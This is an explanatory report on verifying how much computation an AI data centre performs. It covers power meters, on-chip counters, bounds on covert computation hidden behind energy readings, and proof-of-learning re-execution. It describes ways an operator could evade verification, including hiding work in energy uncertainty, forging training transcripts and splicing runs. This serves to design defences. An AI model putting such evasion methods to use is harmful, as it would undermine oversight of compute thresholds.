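Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same open design and perhaps develop it together. A state that hid a flaw in the design would have the same flaw in its own data centres. Open designs may also receive more scrutiny. One of their interviewees knew of a hardware-security laboratory that ran about 90% of its test attacks on open-source systems, which are easier to study and whose developers are more willing to make changes.

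The operator then has to confirm that the devices match the design. Its staff could oversee manufacture and assembly, scan the finished meters and take a random sample apart. To examine a chip fully, a laboratory removes its layers one at a time and scans each with an electron microscope. It must check that the circuits match the declared layout and that the layout matches the declared design. The most complex chips have up to 100 layers, though a meter's processor can be much simpler. Baker and colleagues note that a laboratory can save time by working on several copies at once, removing layers down to a different depth on each.

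The operator can use the same sampling formula to check the meters for spying equipment, but sampling protects the operator less than it protects the verifier. Taking apart 300 meters would give a 95% chance of finding spying equipment if 1% of the meters contained it. The verifier can tolerate a few altered meters because they hide little computation, but a single spying device beside the right server could steal something valuable. The operator would therefore want to scan every meter and restrict what the meters can send.

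After testing a meter, neither side can safely leave the other alone with it. They could guard the meters jointly until installation, or each attach its own seals. Arms-control researchers have also proposed building more devices than necessary and choosing at random which to install and which to take apart. A manufacturer that kept copies of the signing keys could forge readings, so each meter should generate its own key after both sides have examined the meter. The verifier also needs a way to cancel any key that is later stolen.

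Restricting what a meter sends can remove most of the opportunity for spying. A meter that takes 5,000 readings a second, at two bytes each, collects 864 megabytes a day. If it reports only the total energy every 15 minutes, in records of 200 bytes, it sends about 19 kilobytes a day. Baker and colleagues recommend that operators physically limit how much the devices send and what they send, in many cases by keeping them off the internet. Keeping them offline would also stop the verifier from sending a harmful command to many meters at once.

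A meter with no internet connection cannot receive a challenge directly from the verifier, which makes it harder to rule out old readings. The operator could relay challenges and records through equipment that accepts only messages of a fixed length and format. If the records are signed but not encrypted, the operator can read each one before releasing it.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on the same problem for seismic stations meant to monitor a nuclear test ban. The host country wanted to read every message from the stations, and the other side wanted proof that nobody had changed the messages. In the 1980s Simmons showed that some signature schemes let the signer hide a secret message in the signature itself. The parties can avoid this by choosing a scheme in which each record has only one valid signature.

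Weapons inspectors have also tried to limit what their instruments reveal. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons without disclosing design secrets. Their solution was to place the detector behind an "information barrier" that displayed only whether the item had passed. When inspectors have to visit a site, representatives of the host country accompany them throughout. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres.

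The operator and the verifier may trust different chip suppliers. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and decide by majority vote. The other two would outvote a single faulty or malicious processor, but each additional supplier also adds an opportunity for sabotage.

### What would a trusted on-chip counter need?

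Unlike a power meter, a counter inside the accelerator cannot be bypassed with a hidden cable. But the rest of the chain, from the counter to the signed reading, is harder to secure. The operator's software must not be able to change or reset the count, or alter it on the way to the firmware that signs it. That firmware needs secure boot and a protected key, as a meter's does, but it runs on a far more complex chip that the operator controls.

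Today's counters, which users can reset, do not meet these requirements. Ansari notes that chipmakers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. The H100 has some of the other components. NVIDIA fuses keys into the chip during manufacture, and secure boot checks the firmware. The chip can also produce signed reports about its state, which a protected area of the server's CPU verifies. These features are meant for cloud customers who share machines with strangers. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

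Secure boot shows which firmware the chip started with, but a count may cover several months, and the firmware could change in that time. Baker and colleagues list several ways to check that the approved firmware stayed in place. The hardware could record any time the chip runs without that firmware in a tally that can only increase. The verifier could request proof at random moments and allow only a very short time for the answer. An electricity meter outside the chip could support even a good on-chip counter by showing that the chip had been running continuously.

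The verifier also needs a reference value for the approved firmware, to compare with the hash that the chip reports. Normally the manufacturer would supply it. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the verifier doesn't trust the manufacturer, the two sides produce the reference together by emulating a compliant start-up. Malicious firmware might still report a false hash of itself, so inspectors may have to take some chips apart and scan the memory where the firmware is stored.

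The extra circuitry might not take up much space. Ansari describes James Petrie's design, in which small security blocks track how much computation a chip may still do. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once each block includes protection against physical attacks, which takes up considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals.

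The industry's record is also a reason for caution. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Many of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed favoured a separate part of the chip used only for security, but NVIDIA's GPUs rely on a processor that also does other work. Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation, where companies are likely to cooperate, and developing separate processors in secure enclosures for international agreements.

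## How much hidden computation can a power reading rule out?

Even a power meter that nobody has tampered with measures joules, whereas a compute threshold is a number of operations. In a preprint dated 18 November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared computation an operator could hide behind such a reading. Their measure, β, is an upper bound on the covert computation that the reading cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. A β of 0.1 would mean that the operator had hidden at most a tenth of that amount. For one NVIDIA A100, the worst case is 1.16. In a test on a real card, the researchers ran covert computation equal to 0.41 of the full-speed amount without their own check detecting it.

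### From watts to operations

A chip computes by switching many tiny circuits, and each switch charges or discharges a small electrical load. The power this takes is dynamic power. Static power comes mainly from current that leaks through the transistors whether or not they switch. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) notes that dynamic power usually accounts for most of the power a chip uses when it is computing heavily.

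Kimpson and colleagues write the total as:

P = r × F + P₀

*P* is the power in watts, and *F* is the number of operations per second. The energy per operation, *r*, is the energy each additional operation uses, usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. *P₀* is the overhead power, which includes leakage, idle draw, cooling and anything else that is not computation. A trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each draw 1 watt.

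The chip's clock frequency does not appear in the equation. At a fixed voltage, a faster clock increases operations and switching in the same proportion, so the energy of each operation stays the same. But a faster clock needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy of each operation.

Suppose a chip draws 300 watts and 100 of them are overhead. The other 200 watts could power 100 trillion operations a second at 2 pJ each, or 200 trillion at 1 pJ. If the overhead was really 60 watts, the chip could have done more operations at either energy. The verifier knows only *P*, and many combinations of *r*, *F* and *P₀* give the same *P*.

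The same ambiguity arises even when no one is hiding anything. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, rewrote a program that multiplies large matrices on NVIDIA's B200, a newer chip that was already running at its 1,000-watt limit. Their version used 5.6% less energy per multiplication than the best one in NVIDIA's library and ran 5.2% faster, so a power meter would have shown about 1,000 watts for both.

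Liu and colleagues also built a model that predicted the energy use of B200 programs with an average error of 0.69%. They had to give it counts of each type of operation and data transfer from the chip's own counters, and a verifier with an external meter does not have those counts. When Liu and colleagues instead assumed a fixed energy per operation, the error averaged 5.9% and reached 25%.

If the operator could vary *r* and *P₀* freely, every moment in a second-by-second power record would be as ambiguous as the total. But real chips can change their power only so fast and do only so many operations per second. Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier who modelled these limits could probably learn more from the detailed record, though their own calculation uses only the total energy.

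### What makes an operation cheap or expensive?

Four things determine the energy per operation, and the operator controls all of them. Kimpson and colleagues measured three on an A100 and estimated the fourth.

| What varies | Most expensive relative to cheapest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times | Measured, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| Values being multiplied | 1.88 times | Measured, from all zeros to patterns that flip every bit |
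| Location of the data | 1.04 times | Measured, on-chip cache against main memory |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 times | Assumed from typical voltages |

Number format has by far the largest effect on energy per operation, since longer numbers need more circuitry for every multiplication. At the extremes, an 8-bit operation on zeros used 0.786 pJ and a 32-bit operation on the most energy-intensive values used 19.5 pJ. One joule could therefore power about 1.3 trillion of these 8-bit operations or 51 billion of these 32-bit operations.

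The values matter because a circuit that receives the same bit twice in a row does not have to switch. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that energy depends less on the values themselves than on how much they change from one row or column of a matrix to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an A100 drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower when multiplying random matrices than when multiplying matrices filled with a fixed value. That is roughly 74% more energy per operation, close to Kimpson and colleagues' result. The paper also cites a study that found changes in power of almost 40%.

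Computing on ordinary data draws power near the top of this range. When Kimpson and colleagues varied only the values in 16-bit multiplications, random numbers used about as much power as a pattern designed to flip every bit. Power use was lower for matrices that were all zeros, had only a few distinct values, or had half their columns set to zero. An operator may therefore struggle to make useful declared work draw as little power as the bottom of the range.

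The data's location made little difference because multiplying large matrices takes a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched. Fetching data from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip, so Kimpson and colleagues expect a much wider range for programs that spend most of their time moving data. Even in matrix multiplication, data movement can use a noticeable share of the energy. Liu and colleagues attribute 17.9% of one standard program's energy on the B200 to data movement, and their own version reduced this to 12.6%.

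The energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. According to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026), NVIDIA and AMD let users set the clock frequency but not the voltage directly, and the chip adjusts the voltage to suit the clock. Kimpson and colleagues did not have permission to fix the clock on the cluster they used. They assumed that the supply is close to 1 volt and can vary by about 10% either way, which would change the energy per operation by a factor of up to (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. On the B200, Liu and colleagues found that the voltage barely changes at low clock speeds and climbs steeply near the maximum.

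The three measured factors multiply to about 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold difference between the least and most energy-intensive cases that Kimpson and colleagues tested, so the factors seem to act almost independently. Including the assumed voltage factor would raise the product to about 40.

### The energy cap

A verifier who knew nothing about the declared work would have to allow for that whole range. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can at least confirm that the declared work ran and that it ran in the declared format. In their main example the format is 16-bit, and an operation in that format on the A100 used between 1.10 pJ (r_lo) and 2.19 pJ (r_hi) of energy.

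The declared share of capacity, *h*, is the number of declared operations divided by the most the chip could have done in the declared format over the same period. F_max is the chip's top speed in that format, so the chip performs h × F_max declared operations per second on average.

Covert work can only add to the energy used, so a reading is suspicious only if it is too high for honest work to explain. The highest reading that honest work can produce comes from doing all the declared operations at r_hi with maximum overhead. If the operator instead did them at r_lo with minimum overhead, the chip would use less energy than the verifier has to allow for, and the operator could use the difference for covert work without raising suspicion.

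The cheaper declared work frees h × F_max × (r_hi − r_lo) joules every second. The lower overhead frees another ΔP₀, the gap between the highest and lowest overhead power. Dividing the sum by r_cov, the least energy that a covert operation can cost, gives the number of covert operations per second. Dividing again by F_max turns this number into a fraction of the machine:

β_en(h) = h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔP₀/(r_cov × F_max)

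For the A100, r_cov is 0.51 pJ, ΔP₀ is 41.2 watts and F_max is 312 trillion operations per second, so the energy cap is about 2.14h + 0.26. Declaring more work raises the cap because the energy used by that work is uncertain, and the operator can fit covert work within that uncertainty. If the operator declares nothing, the cap is the 0.26 from the overhead.

This calculation requires only that each covert operation add at least r_cov to the energy used. It does not require a single straight line relating power to speed for every program, though a line does fit reasonably well for similar programs. Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications of ten shapes at widely different speeds. Among the multiplications limited by arithmetic, a line accounted for 99% of the variation in power.

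### The capacity cap

Covert work also takes time on the chip. The declared operations occupy at least a fraction *h* of the period even at full speed, which leaves at most 1 − h. The covert work may use a faster format than the declared work, and γ (gamma) is the ratio of the two top speeds. The most covert work that fits in the remaining time is:

(1 − h)γ

An A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed, so γ is 2 when the declared work is 16-bit and the covert work is 8-bit. An operator who declares 16-bit work that takes up half of the chip's time could use the other half to run as many 8-bit operations as the chip could run 16-bit operations in the whole period.

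### The worst case on an A100

Hidden work has to satisfy both caps, so β is the smaller of the two. The energy cap rises as the declared share grows, and the capacity cap falls. β is therefore highest where they cross:

2.14h + 0.26 = 2(1 − h)

This gives an *h* of 0.42 and a β of 1.16.

| Declared share (h) | Energy cap | Capacity cap | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
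| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

For one second at the peak, the operator declares 131 trillion 16-bit operations, 42% of what the chip could do. At 2.19 pJ each they would use 287 joules, but at 1.10 pJ they use only 144, which frees 143 joules. The overhead frees another 41. At 0.51 pJ each, these 184 joules are enough for 361 trillion covert 8-bit operations. The chip has time for almost exactly that many, because it can do 624 trillion a second and therefore 362 trillion in the remaining 58% of the second.

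The operator would then have hidden nearly three operations for every one it declared. The total of 361 trillion is also more than the 312 trillion 16-bit operations that the chip could have done in the whole second. β can exceed 1 because its unit is a full period of work in the declared format, while the covert work uses a format that runs twice as fast. If both kinds of work had to use the same format, γ would be 1 and β could not exceed 1.

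The table also shows when a power reading helps. Without a meter, a verifier could still work out the capacity cap from the chip's published speeds. If the operator says that a chip stood idle, the meter reduces the possible hidden work from 2 machines to 0.26. Once the declared share passes 0.42, the meter does not reduce the bound, because the capacity cap is already lower than the limit from the power reading. Real training runs at about half of the theoretical peak, which is usually past that point. On these figures, a power meter would therefore be more useful for checking chips that are supposedly idle or lightly used than chips that are busy training a declared model.

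### How the researchers measured the inputs

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per declared operation with a program that only multiplies square matrices. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes 2n³ operations, so they knew the number of operations without counting them on the chip. With 2,048 rows, each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations. They ran multiplications back to back for about 1.5 seconds, read the chip's energy counter before and after, and divided the increase by the number of operations.

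They repeated this for 60 combinations of five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of values. To vary the data location, they either reused one pair of matrices that fitted in the chip's cache or rotated through eight pairs, which forced the chip to keep fetching data from main memory. To isolate the effect of one factor, they held the other two fixed, compared the cases that used the most and least energy, and took the median of these comparisons. The 16-bit combinations gave the figures of 1.10 and 2.19 pJ.

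The overhead comes from 25 power readings of a chip with no declared work running, five in each of five idle states. The lowest was 62.9 watts, on a chip that had not yet been set up to run any program. The highest was 96.2 watts, immediately after a heavy job, and over the next four readings the power fell to 76.5 watts as the chip settled. Kimpson and colleagues kept the brief peak because an operator could leave the chip in that state on purpose. With a 5% allowance for meter error, the range becomes 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a difference of 41.2 watts. Using the median of each idle state instead would have changed the result little, giving a difference of 23.9 watts and a β of about 1.1.

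The energy of a covert operation was harder to measure. A chip draws power even when idle, so an operator who fills idle time with covert work adds only the energy used above that idle level. Dividing total energy by total operations would overstate this extra energy. Kimpson and colleagues instead used ten-second periods, each containing the same block of declared 16-bit work, which took about three seconds. They added different amounts of covert work and left the chip idle for the remaining time. Energy rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the amount of covert work, and the slope of that line is the energy of each additional operation.

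The slope was 0.53 pJ for 8-bit operations and 0.77 pJ for 16-bit ones. Simple division would have added 0.26 pJ to the 8-bit figure and made β look smaller. The researchers used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, because a cheaper covert operation makes the estimate of hidden work larger and therefore safer for the verifier. (The figures for declared work do come from simple division, but both contain a similar share of the overhead, which mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other.)

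The 0.51 pJ figure may be too low for a real violation. The covert test multiplied matrices of zeros, which use the least energy and always give a product of zero. An operator secretly training a model would need real data, which uses more energy per operation, so the same number of joules would allow less hidden work. A verifier who could rule out such all-zero operations would get a much lower β.

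### How much could a real chip hide?

A β of 1.16 requires declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest overhead, and covert work that uses the least energy, all at once. Kimpson and colleagues did not show that any one program can do this. The capacity cap also uses NVIDIA's published top speeds, which their programs did not reach. They measured 247 trillion operations a second for 16-bit work and 308 trillion for 8-bit, a ratio of 1.25 instead of the published 2. With the measured speeds, β would be 0.91.

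To find out how much of this an operator could use in practice, the researchers compared real runs on another A100. In the most successful one, the chip did 0.41 of a machine's worth of covert work on top of a declared share of 21.6%, and its total energy stayed within the limit they would have accepted for an honest run. The formula gives 0.72 for the same declared share. The repetition that used the most energy came within 1% of the limit.

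The true worst case for this chip and this check therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower figure is better supported because a real chip reached it. But it is only the most that this team managed to hide, and a more skilled operator might hide more. At declared shares above about 24%, the team's programs were too slow to fit the declared and covert work into the same period.

Even at the lower figure, with each chip hiding 0.41 of a machine's computation, 10,000 A100s would perform about 4 × 10^25 undeclared operations in a year. They would reach 10^26, the threshold in the former US executive order, in about two and a half years. At 1.16 machines each, they would reach it in less than eleven months. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone constrain computation only weakly.

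### How far do the figures apply?

All the measurements come from one chip model, one driver version and one cluster. Kimpson and colleagues repeated the energy measurements on three more A100s and found differences of only 2 to 3%, but four cards give little information about the variation in a large data centre. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) covers more than 90% of the GPUs in five large computing centres and reports that the performance of nominally identical chips varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%. According to *ClusterBench* (2026), one cause is that small manufacturing differences change how fast each chip can run and how much current it leaks. Liu and colleagues had to fit their energy model separately for each card, even for cards of the same type.

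Newer chips may leave more room for hidden computation. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 1,926 trillion operations a second on a B200 for 16-bit numbers and 7,700 trillion for 4-bit numbers, which makes γ about 4. Changing only γ in the A100 calculation would raise β from 1.16 to about 1.56. This increase shows how much the result depends on the fastest format a chip supports. It is not an estimate for the B200, whose energy per operation is different.

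The lack of control over the clock is more serious, because it affects the upper end of the range. The chip's clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz during the main energy measurements. An operator could choose a slower clock and a lower voltage, which would reduce the energy needed for the declared work and probably for the covert work too. If both energy figures fell by a third and nothing else changed, the formula would give a β of about 1.5. The real increase would be smaller, because a slower clock would also allow fewer operations. Even so, 1.16 is an upper limit only for the clock speeds tested.

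The researchers read the chip's own energy counter, whereas a verifier would use an external meter, which adds uncertainty about cooling and conversion losses. Calibration errors matter less, because the formula for β divides one measured energy by another, so a counter that was wrong by the same percentage throughout would hardly change the result. An external meter that read 1% low at 400 watts would miss 4 watts, enough for about 0.025 of a machine.

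Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for many chips behind a shared meter. The operator could choose how to spread the declared work and use the energy saved on a busy chip for covert work on an idle one. The most computation it could hide would depend on how it divided the work and the number formats between the chips. A separate meter for each accelerator would prevent the operator from shifting energy between chips, but only if it also had to declare which chip did which work. Multiplying 1.16 by the number of chips is therefore a rough guide at best.

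Finally, β holds only if the declared work ran, which the verifier has to confirm by other means. If the operator skipped it, they could use its time and energy for covert work. In the worked example, the chip could then spend nearly the whole second on 8-bit operations and hide close to two machines' worth of computation instead of 1.16.

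## What else must the verifier know to tighten the bound?

The worst-case β of 1.16 for an A100 is already based on the assumptions that the declared work ran and that it ran in the declared number format, neither of which a power meter can confirm. To reduce β further, the verifier must either learn more about the declared work or make assumptions about the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much each additional fact or assumption would help, and find that all of them together reduce β to 0.059. With the methods available today, β would probably stay close to 1.

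### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use sensors outside the chips for compute accounting, which compares declared work with everything the chips did or could have done.

The simplest is to count chip-hours. Electricity meters show when the chips were active, and the verifier works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

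Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on useful work. Suppose 10,000 A100s were active for 100 days, a total of 24 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations. At 50% utilisation, that run would take about 17.8 million chip-hours. The operator may have used the other 6.2 million chip-hours for something else, or its software may have reached only 37% utilisation. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high utilisation, so that an operator cannot gain by understating its efficiency. An honest but inefficient operator would then fail the check, so they also suggest that the verifier help such operators improve their software.

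A second method converts the power readings into operations, and β measures how uncertain that conversion is. In training, programs often repeat some calculations because this is faster than storing and fetching the results, so the chip does more operations than the model requires. An operator could overstate this repetition to hide operations used for something else. The verifier could limit or forbid the repetition, but forbidding it would make training much less efficient. Inference normally involves no repetition of this kind, so the method suits inference better than training.

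The third method compares the pattern of a chip's power draw with the pattern expected from the declared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a version of it on one NVIDIA H200, measuring current with a coil around the supply cable. A statistical model fitted only to recordings of declared work (inference and idling) flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when the training was disguised. But if the operator secretly trains during those recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. The method also doesn't count operations, so it gives no new value of β.

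Regulators could do similar accounting without sensors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's total from allocation logs and billing records and then report it twice a year to the US agency that controls chip exports. This works only if the regulator trusts the cloud company's records.

### Re-running the declared work

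Different work can use the same amount of energy, so an operator could declare three weeks of training, run something else during that time and still produce a matching energy reading. The verifier therefore asks for the results of the declared work and recomputes a random part of them.

For training, this method is called proof-of-learning, after the 2021 paper *Proof-of-Learning*. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records the data in the order used, along with settings such as the random seed. Shavit calls the whole record a training transcript. The operator has to commit to this transcript before learning which tests the verifier will run.

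The verifier then chooses two neighbouring checkpoints at random. It loads the first onto hardware it trusts and trains on the recorded data up to the point where the operator saved the second. The verifier accepts this part of the record if the distance between its own weights and the operator's is below a set limit, as *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes.

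Checking a sample can take little computation. If a transcript has 1,000 segments of equal length and a fifth of them are false, re-running 14 segments gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. This takes about 1.4% of the computation used in the original training run.

The weights rarely match exactly because computers round their results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same program can give different results on different hardware, or on the same hardware with a different schedule. These small differences can build up over a training run. Forcing the chips to use a fixed order avoids this but often slows them considerably.

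Inference is easier to reproduce. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a verifier that knows the type of hardware and a few details of the software can match the outputs bit for bit. It can also simulate the chip's rounding on ordinary processors. Tens to hundreds of these processors, running continuously, could check enough random samples to catch an operator that misreports a percentage of its inference, however large its total output.

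A successful re-run doesn't show when the operator did the original work, or on which chips. An operator could present old results as new, or results from a hidden data centre as the work of the monitored one. Baker and colleagues suggest making some outputs depend on a number that the verifier supplies, which would prove that the operator produced those outputs after receiving it. Cankaya and colleagues propose timestamped hashes of the cluster's network traffic, which could help tie the work to a place and time.

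### Faked training records

An operator gains capacity for hidden work only if faking a transcript takes less computation than the training it describes. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes one such fake, which exploits the small difference in weights that the verifier allows for rounding. The operator invents a series of checkpoints that lie very close together, then alters the training data so that training on it hardly changes the weights. When the verifier re-runs the segment between two checkpoints, the resulting weights stay near the first checkpoint and so fall within the allowed difference from the second.

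*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) instead measures the error relative to how far the weights moved between the two checkpoints. In the fake above, the error would be about as large as the whole movement, so the transcript should fail.

Another way to cheat is to join parts of different training runs and present them as one run. Almost every segment is genuine, so re-running a random sample will probably miss the join. If only one of 1,000 segments is false, a sample of 14 has a 1.4% chance of including it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* therefore adds checks that take little enough computation to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights or in the model's error on test data.

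The verifier can also require a random starting point and a random order for the data. Baker and colleagues consider the random order a powerful defence because it defeats any fake that depends on a carefully chosen order, but it doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data the model supposedly saw last, as a genuine checkpoint should.

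Some fakes rely on the code instead of the data. A supposed training program might replace the model's weights with values hidden in the data files. The verifier can require the program to have separate functions for calculating the model's error, calculating the gradient of that error and updating the weights, as in normal training. It can then use its own code to check the gradient.

For compute accounting, the greatest danger may be that the operator exaggerates how much work it did. It could declare the same job twice, or submit code full of useless calculations that it never ran. It could also declare a large model whose answers a smaller one can predict. To counter these tricks, Baker and colleagues propose checking for duplicate jobs, inspecting the code for useless calculations, and requiring the operator to reproduce the model's internal values as well as its answers. They think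 the useless calculations would be the hardest to detect.

These defences would make faking harder, but they have had only limited testing, and no proof rules out new attacks. One defence is also somewhat circular, because limiting the computation available for making fakes requires compute accounting, which itself requires genuine transcripts.

Cryptographic proofs could avoid some of these problems, but *OVIG* (2026) reports that they still require too much computation for routine training of large models. For inference, Kimpson and colleagues cite an attack in which a "hollow" model passes a cryptographic check with very little computation.

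### What each restriction demands

Kimpson and colleagues start with the format check and add one restriction at a time. Each value of β in the table depends on all the restrictions above it.

| Restriction added | Learned or assumed? | Available today? | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work ran in its declared format | Learned | Only with the checks described above | 1.16 |
| Clock speed and data location observed | Learned | No | No figure |
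| Declared work re-run and its energy measured | Learned, with an assumed margin for hardware differences | Not without the clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested programs | Assumed | Needs no equipment | 0.071 |
| Chip never in its lowest-power idle state | Assumed | Needs no equipment | 0.059 |

Without the format check, the verifier would have to allow for anything from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per declared operation. With that range and everything else unchanged, the formula would give a β of about 1.9. Bit-exact re-execution could provide the check for inference, since a different format would round differently.

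Re-running the work also shows how much energy it needs. The verifier uses the operator's actual data, so the operator can no longer run the job on low-energy values and claim they were high-energy ones. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ then shrinks to the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ, which brings β down to 0.34. The differences they measured among A100s, 0.02 to 0.04 pJ, would give 0.29 to 0.32. For chips from another manufacturer, they try 0.2 pJ, which gives about 0.54.

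Re-execution also makes the meter useful for busy chips. With only the format check, a chip that spends half its capacity on declared work has a β of 1, because the remaining time is the tighter limit. According to the formula, re-execution would reduce β to about 0.31.

The verifier can check results on ordinary processors but can't use them to determine how much energy an A100 would have used. It needs the same kind of chip, which may come from a manufacturer it doesn't trust. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip's behaviour with a theoretical model of the chip and with the same program adapted to other hardware. Full simulation would take about 10,000 times the resources needed to run the program normally, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

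The next restriction is on the hidden work, which the verifier cannot re-run. The earlier worst case assumed 8-bit multiplications of zeros at 0.51 pJ each, which compute nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues replaced them with one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, processing real text. Most of its multiplications used 8-bit integers, and the rest used 16-bit numbers. Each additional operation took 2.54 pJ in one of the two configurations they tested and 3.21 pJ in the other. Their calculation uses 2.53 pJ, the lower limit of the statistical uncertainty. At that value, the same spare energy is enough for about a fifth as many operations, and β falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

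That reduction comes entirely from an assumption about the operator. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful computation uses at least 2.53 pJ, and a more efficient program might use less. Even without re-execution, adding the assumption to the format check would reduce β from 1.16 to about 0.40, according to the formula.

The last restriction narrows the range of overhead power. A chip that is busy throughout the period must draw more power than one that has not been set up to run a program, so Kimpson and colleagues use only the readings taken after setup. This raises the lowest reading from 62.9 to 73.4 watts. With the allowance for meter error, the range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and β falls to 0.059. About 70% of what remains comes from uncertainty about the overhead. If a trusted sensor could measure the overhead directly, β would fall to about 0.030.

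Kimpson and colleagues also consider an operator whose hidden work is all 16-bit. They argue that this assumption would be reasonable for training a frontier model on an A100, because training with 8-bit integers is not a practical way to reach frontier capability. The hidden work would then lose its speed advantage and use at least 0.76 pJ per operation. β would be 0.66 with the format check and 0.23 with re-execution. They do not combine this assumption with the transformer measurements, because both change the assumed energy of hidden work. The assumption may be less safe for newer chips that can train in 8-bit floating-point formats.

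### Why the clock matters

The value of 0.34 holds only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the declared work ran, because the speed affects the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. If the verifier doesn't know the speed, it must allow for the most energy-intensive setting, even if the operator used a more efficient one.

With the assumed voltage factor of about 1.5, a job that uses 2.19 pJ per operation at the highest voltage would use about 1.46 pJ at the lowest. The gap of 0.73 pJ is nearly 15 times the assumed difference between chips, and putting it into the formula gives a β of about 0.98. Re-execution without a known clock is therefore hardly better than checking the format. The true β could be somewhat lower, because a slower clock would also leave less time for hidden work.

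Kimpson and colleagues give no separate β for observing the clock and the data's location, because they have not measured the voltage factor and see no method that a verifier could deploy now. The chip could sign its own clock readings, but Ansari finds that today's commercial attestation still falls well short of resisting a state with physical access to the chips, though the gap is narrowing. The data centre could fix the clock speed by policy, but the operator administers the machines, so the verifier would still need to know that the operator had not changed the speed.

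An antenna beside the rack might provide an independent reading of the clock speed. A circuit that switches at a certain frequency emits radio waves at that frequency and its multiples. If the verifier could identify the clock speed from these emissions, it could look up the corresponding voltage in the chip's table of settings. It would then know which setting to use when re-running the work, and the factor of 1.5 would disappear.

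Other researchers have measured magnetic signals from a GPU's power circuits, but Kimpson and colleagues leave the antenna to future work. The antenna would have to separate the signals of many chips in the same rack, and the table of voltages would have to be genuine. The coil used in the H200 test could not serve as this antenna because it responds only up to 30 megahertz, while the A100's clock ran at more than 1,300 megahertz.

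### What this could mean for a large cluster

Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their results beyond one chip, so any figure for a cluster is only a rough extrapolation. At their 16-bit peak, 10,000 A100s could do about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Multiplying that capacity by three of the values gives:

| Share of capacity hidden | Hidden operations in 100 days | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
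|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (achieved in a test) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 0.34 (limit with re-execution and a known clock) | 9 × 10^24 | 109 days | 3 years |
| 0.059 (limit with every restriction) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years | 17 years |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26. An operator that could hide 0.41 of each chip's capacity would pass the EU threshold within the 100 days. Under the tightest limit, it would need well over a year and a half to pass the EU threshold, and reaching California's would be impractical with this cluster.

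The first two rows may overstate the danger, because they count multiplications of zeros, which cannot train a model. The third row counts useful work, but its figure holds only if the operator cannot find a program that uses less energy than the two tested.

A larger cluster leaves room for more hidden operations at the same β. With 100,000 A100s, even a β of 0.059 would allow 1.6 × 10^25 hidden operations in 100 days, more than the EU threshold. A verifier would therefore need a lower β for larger data centres to keep hidden work below a fixed number of operations.

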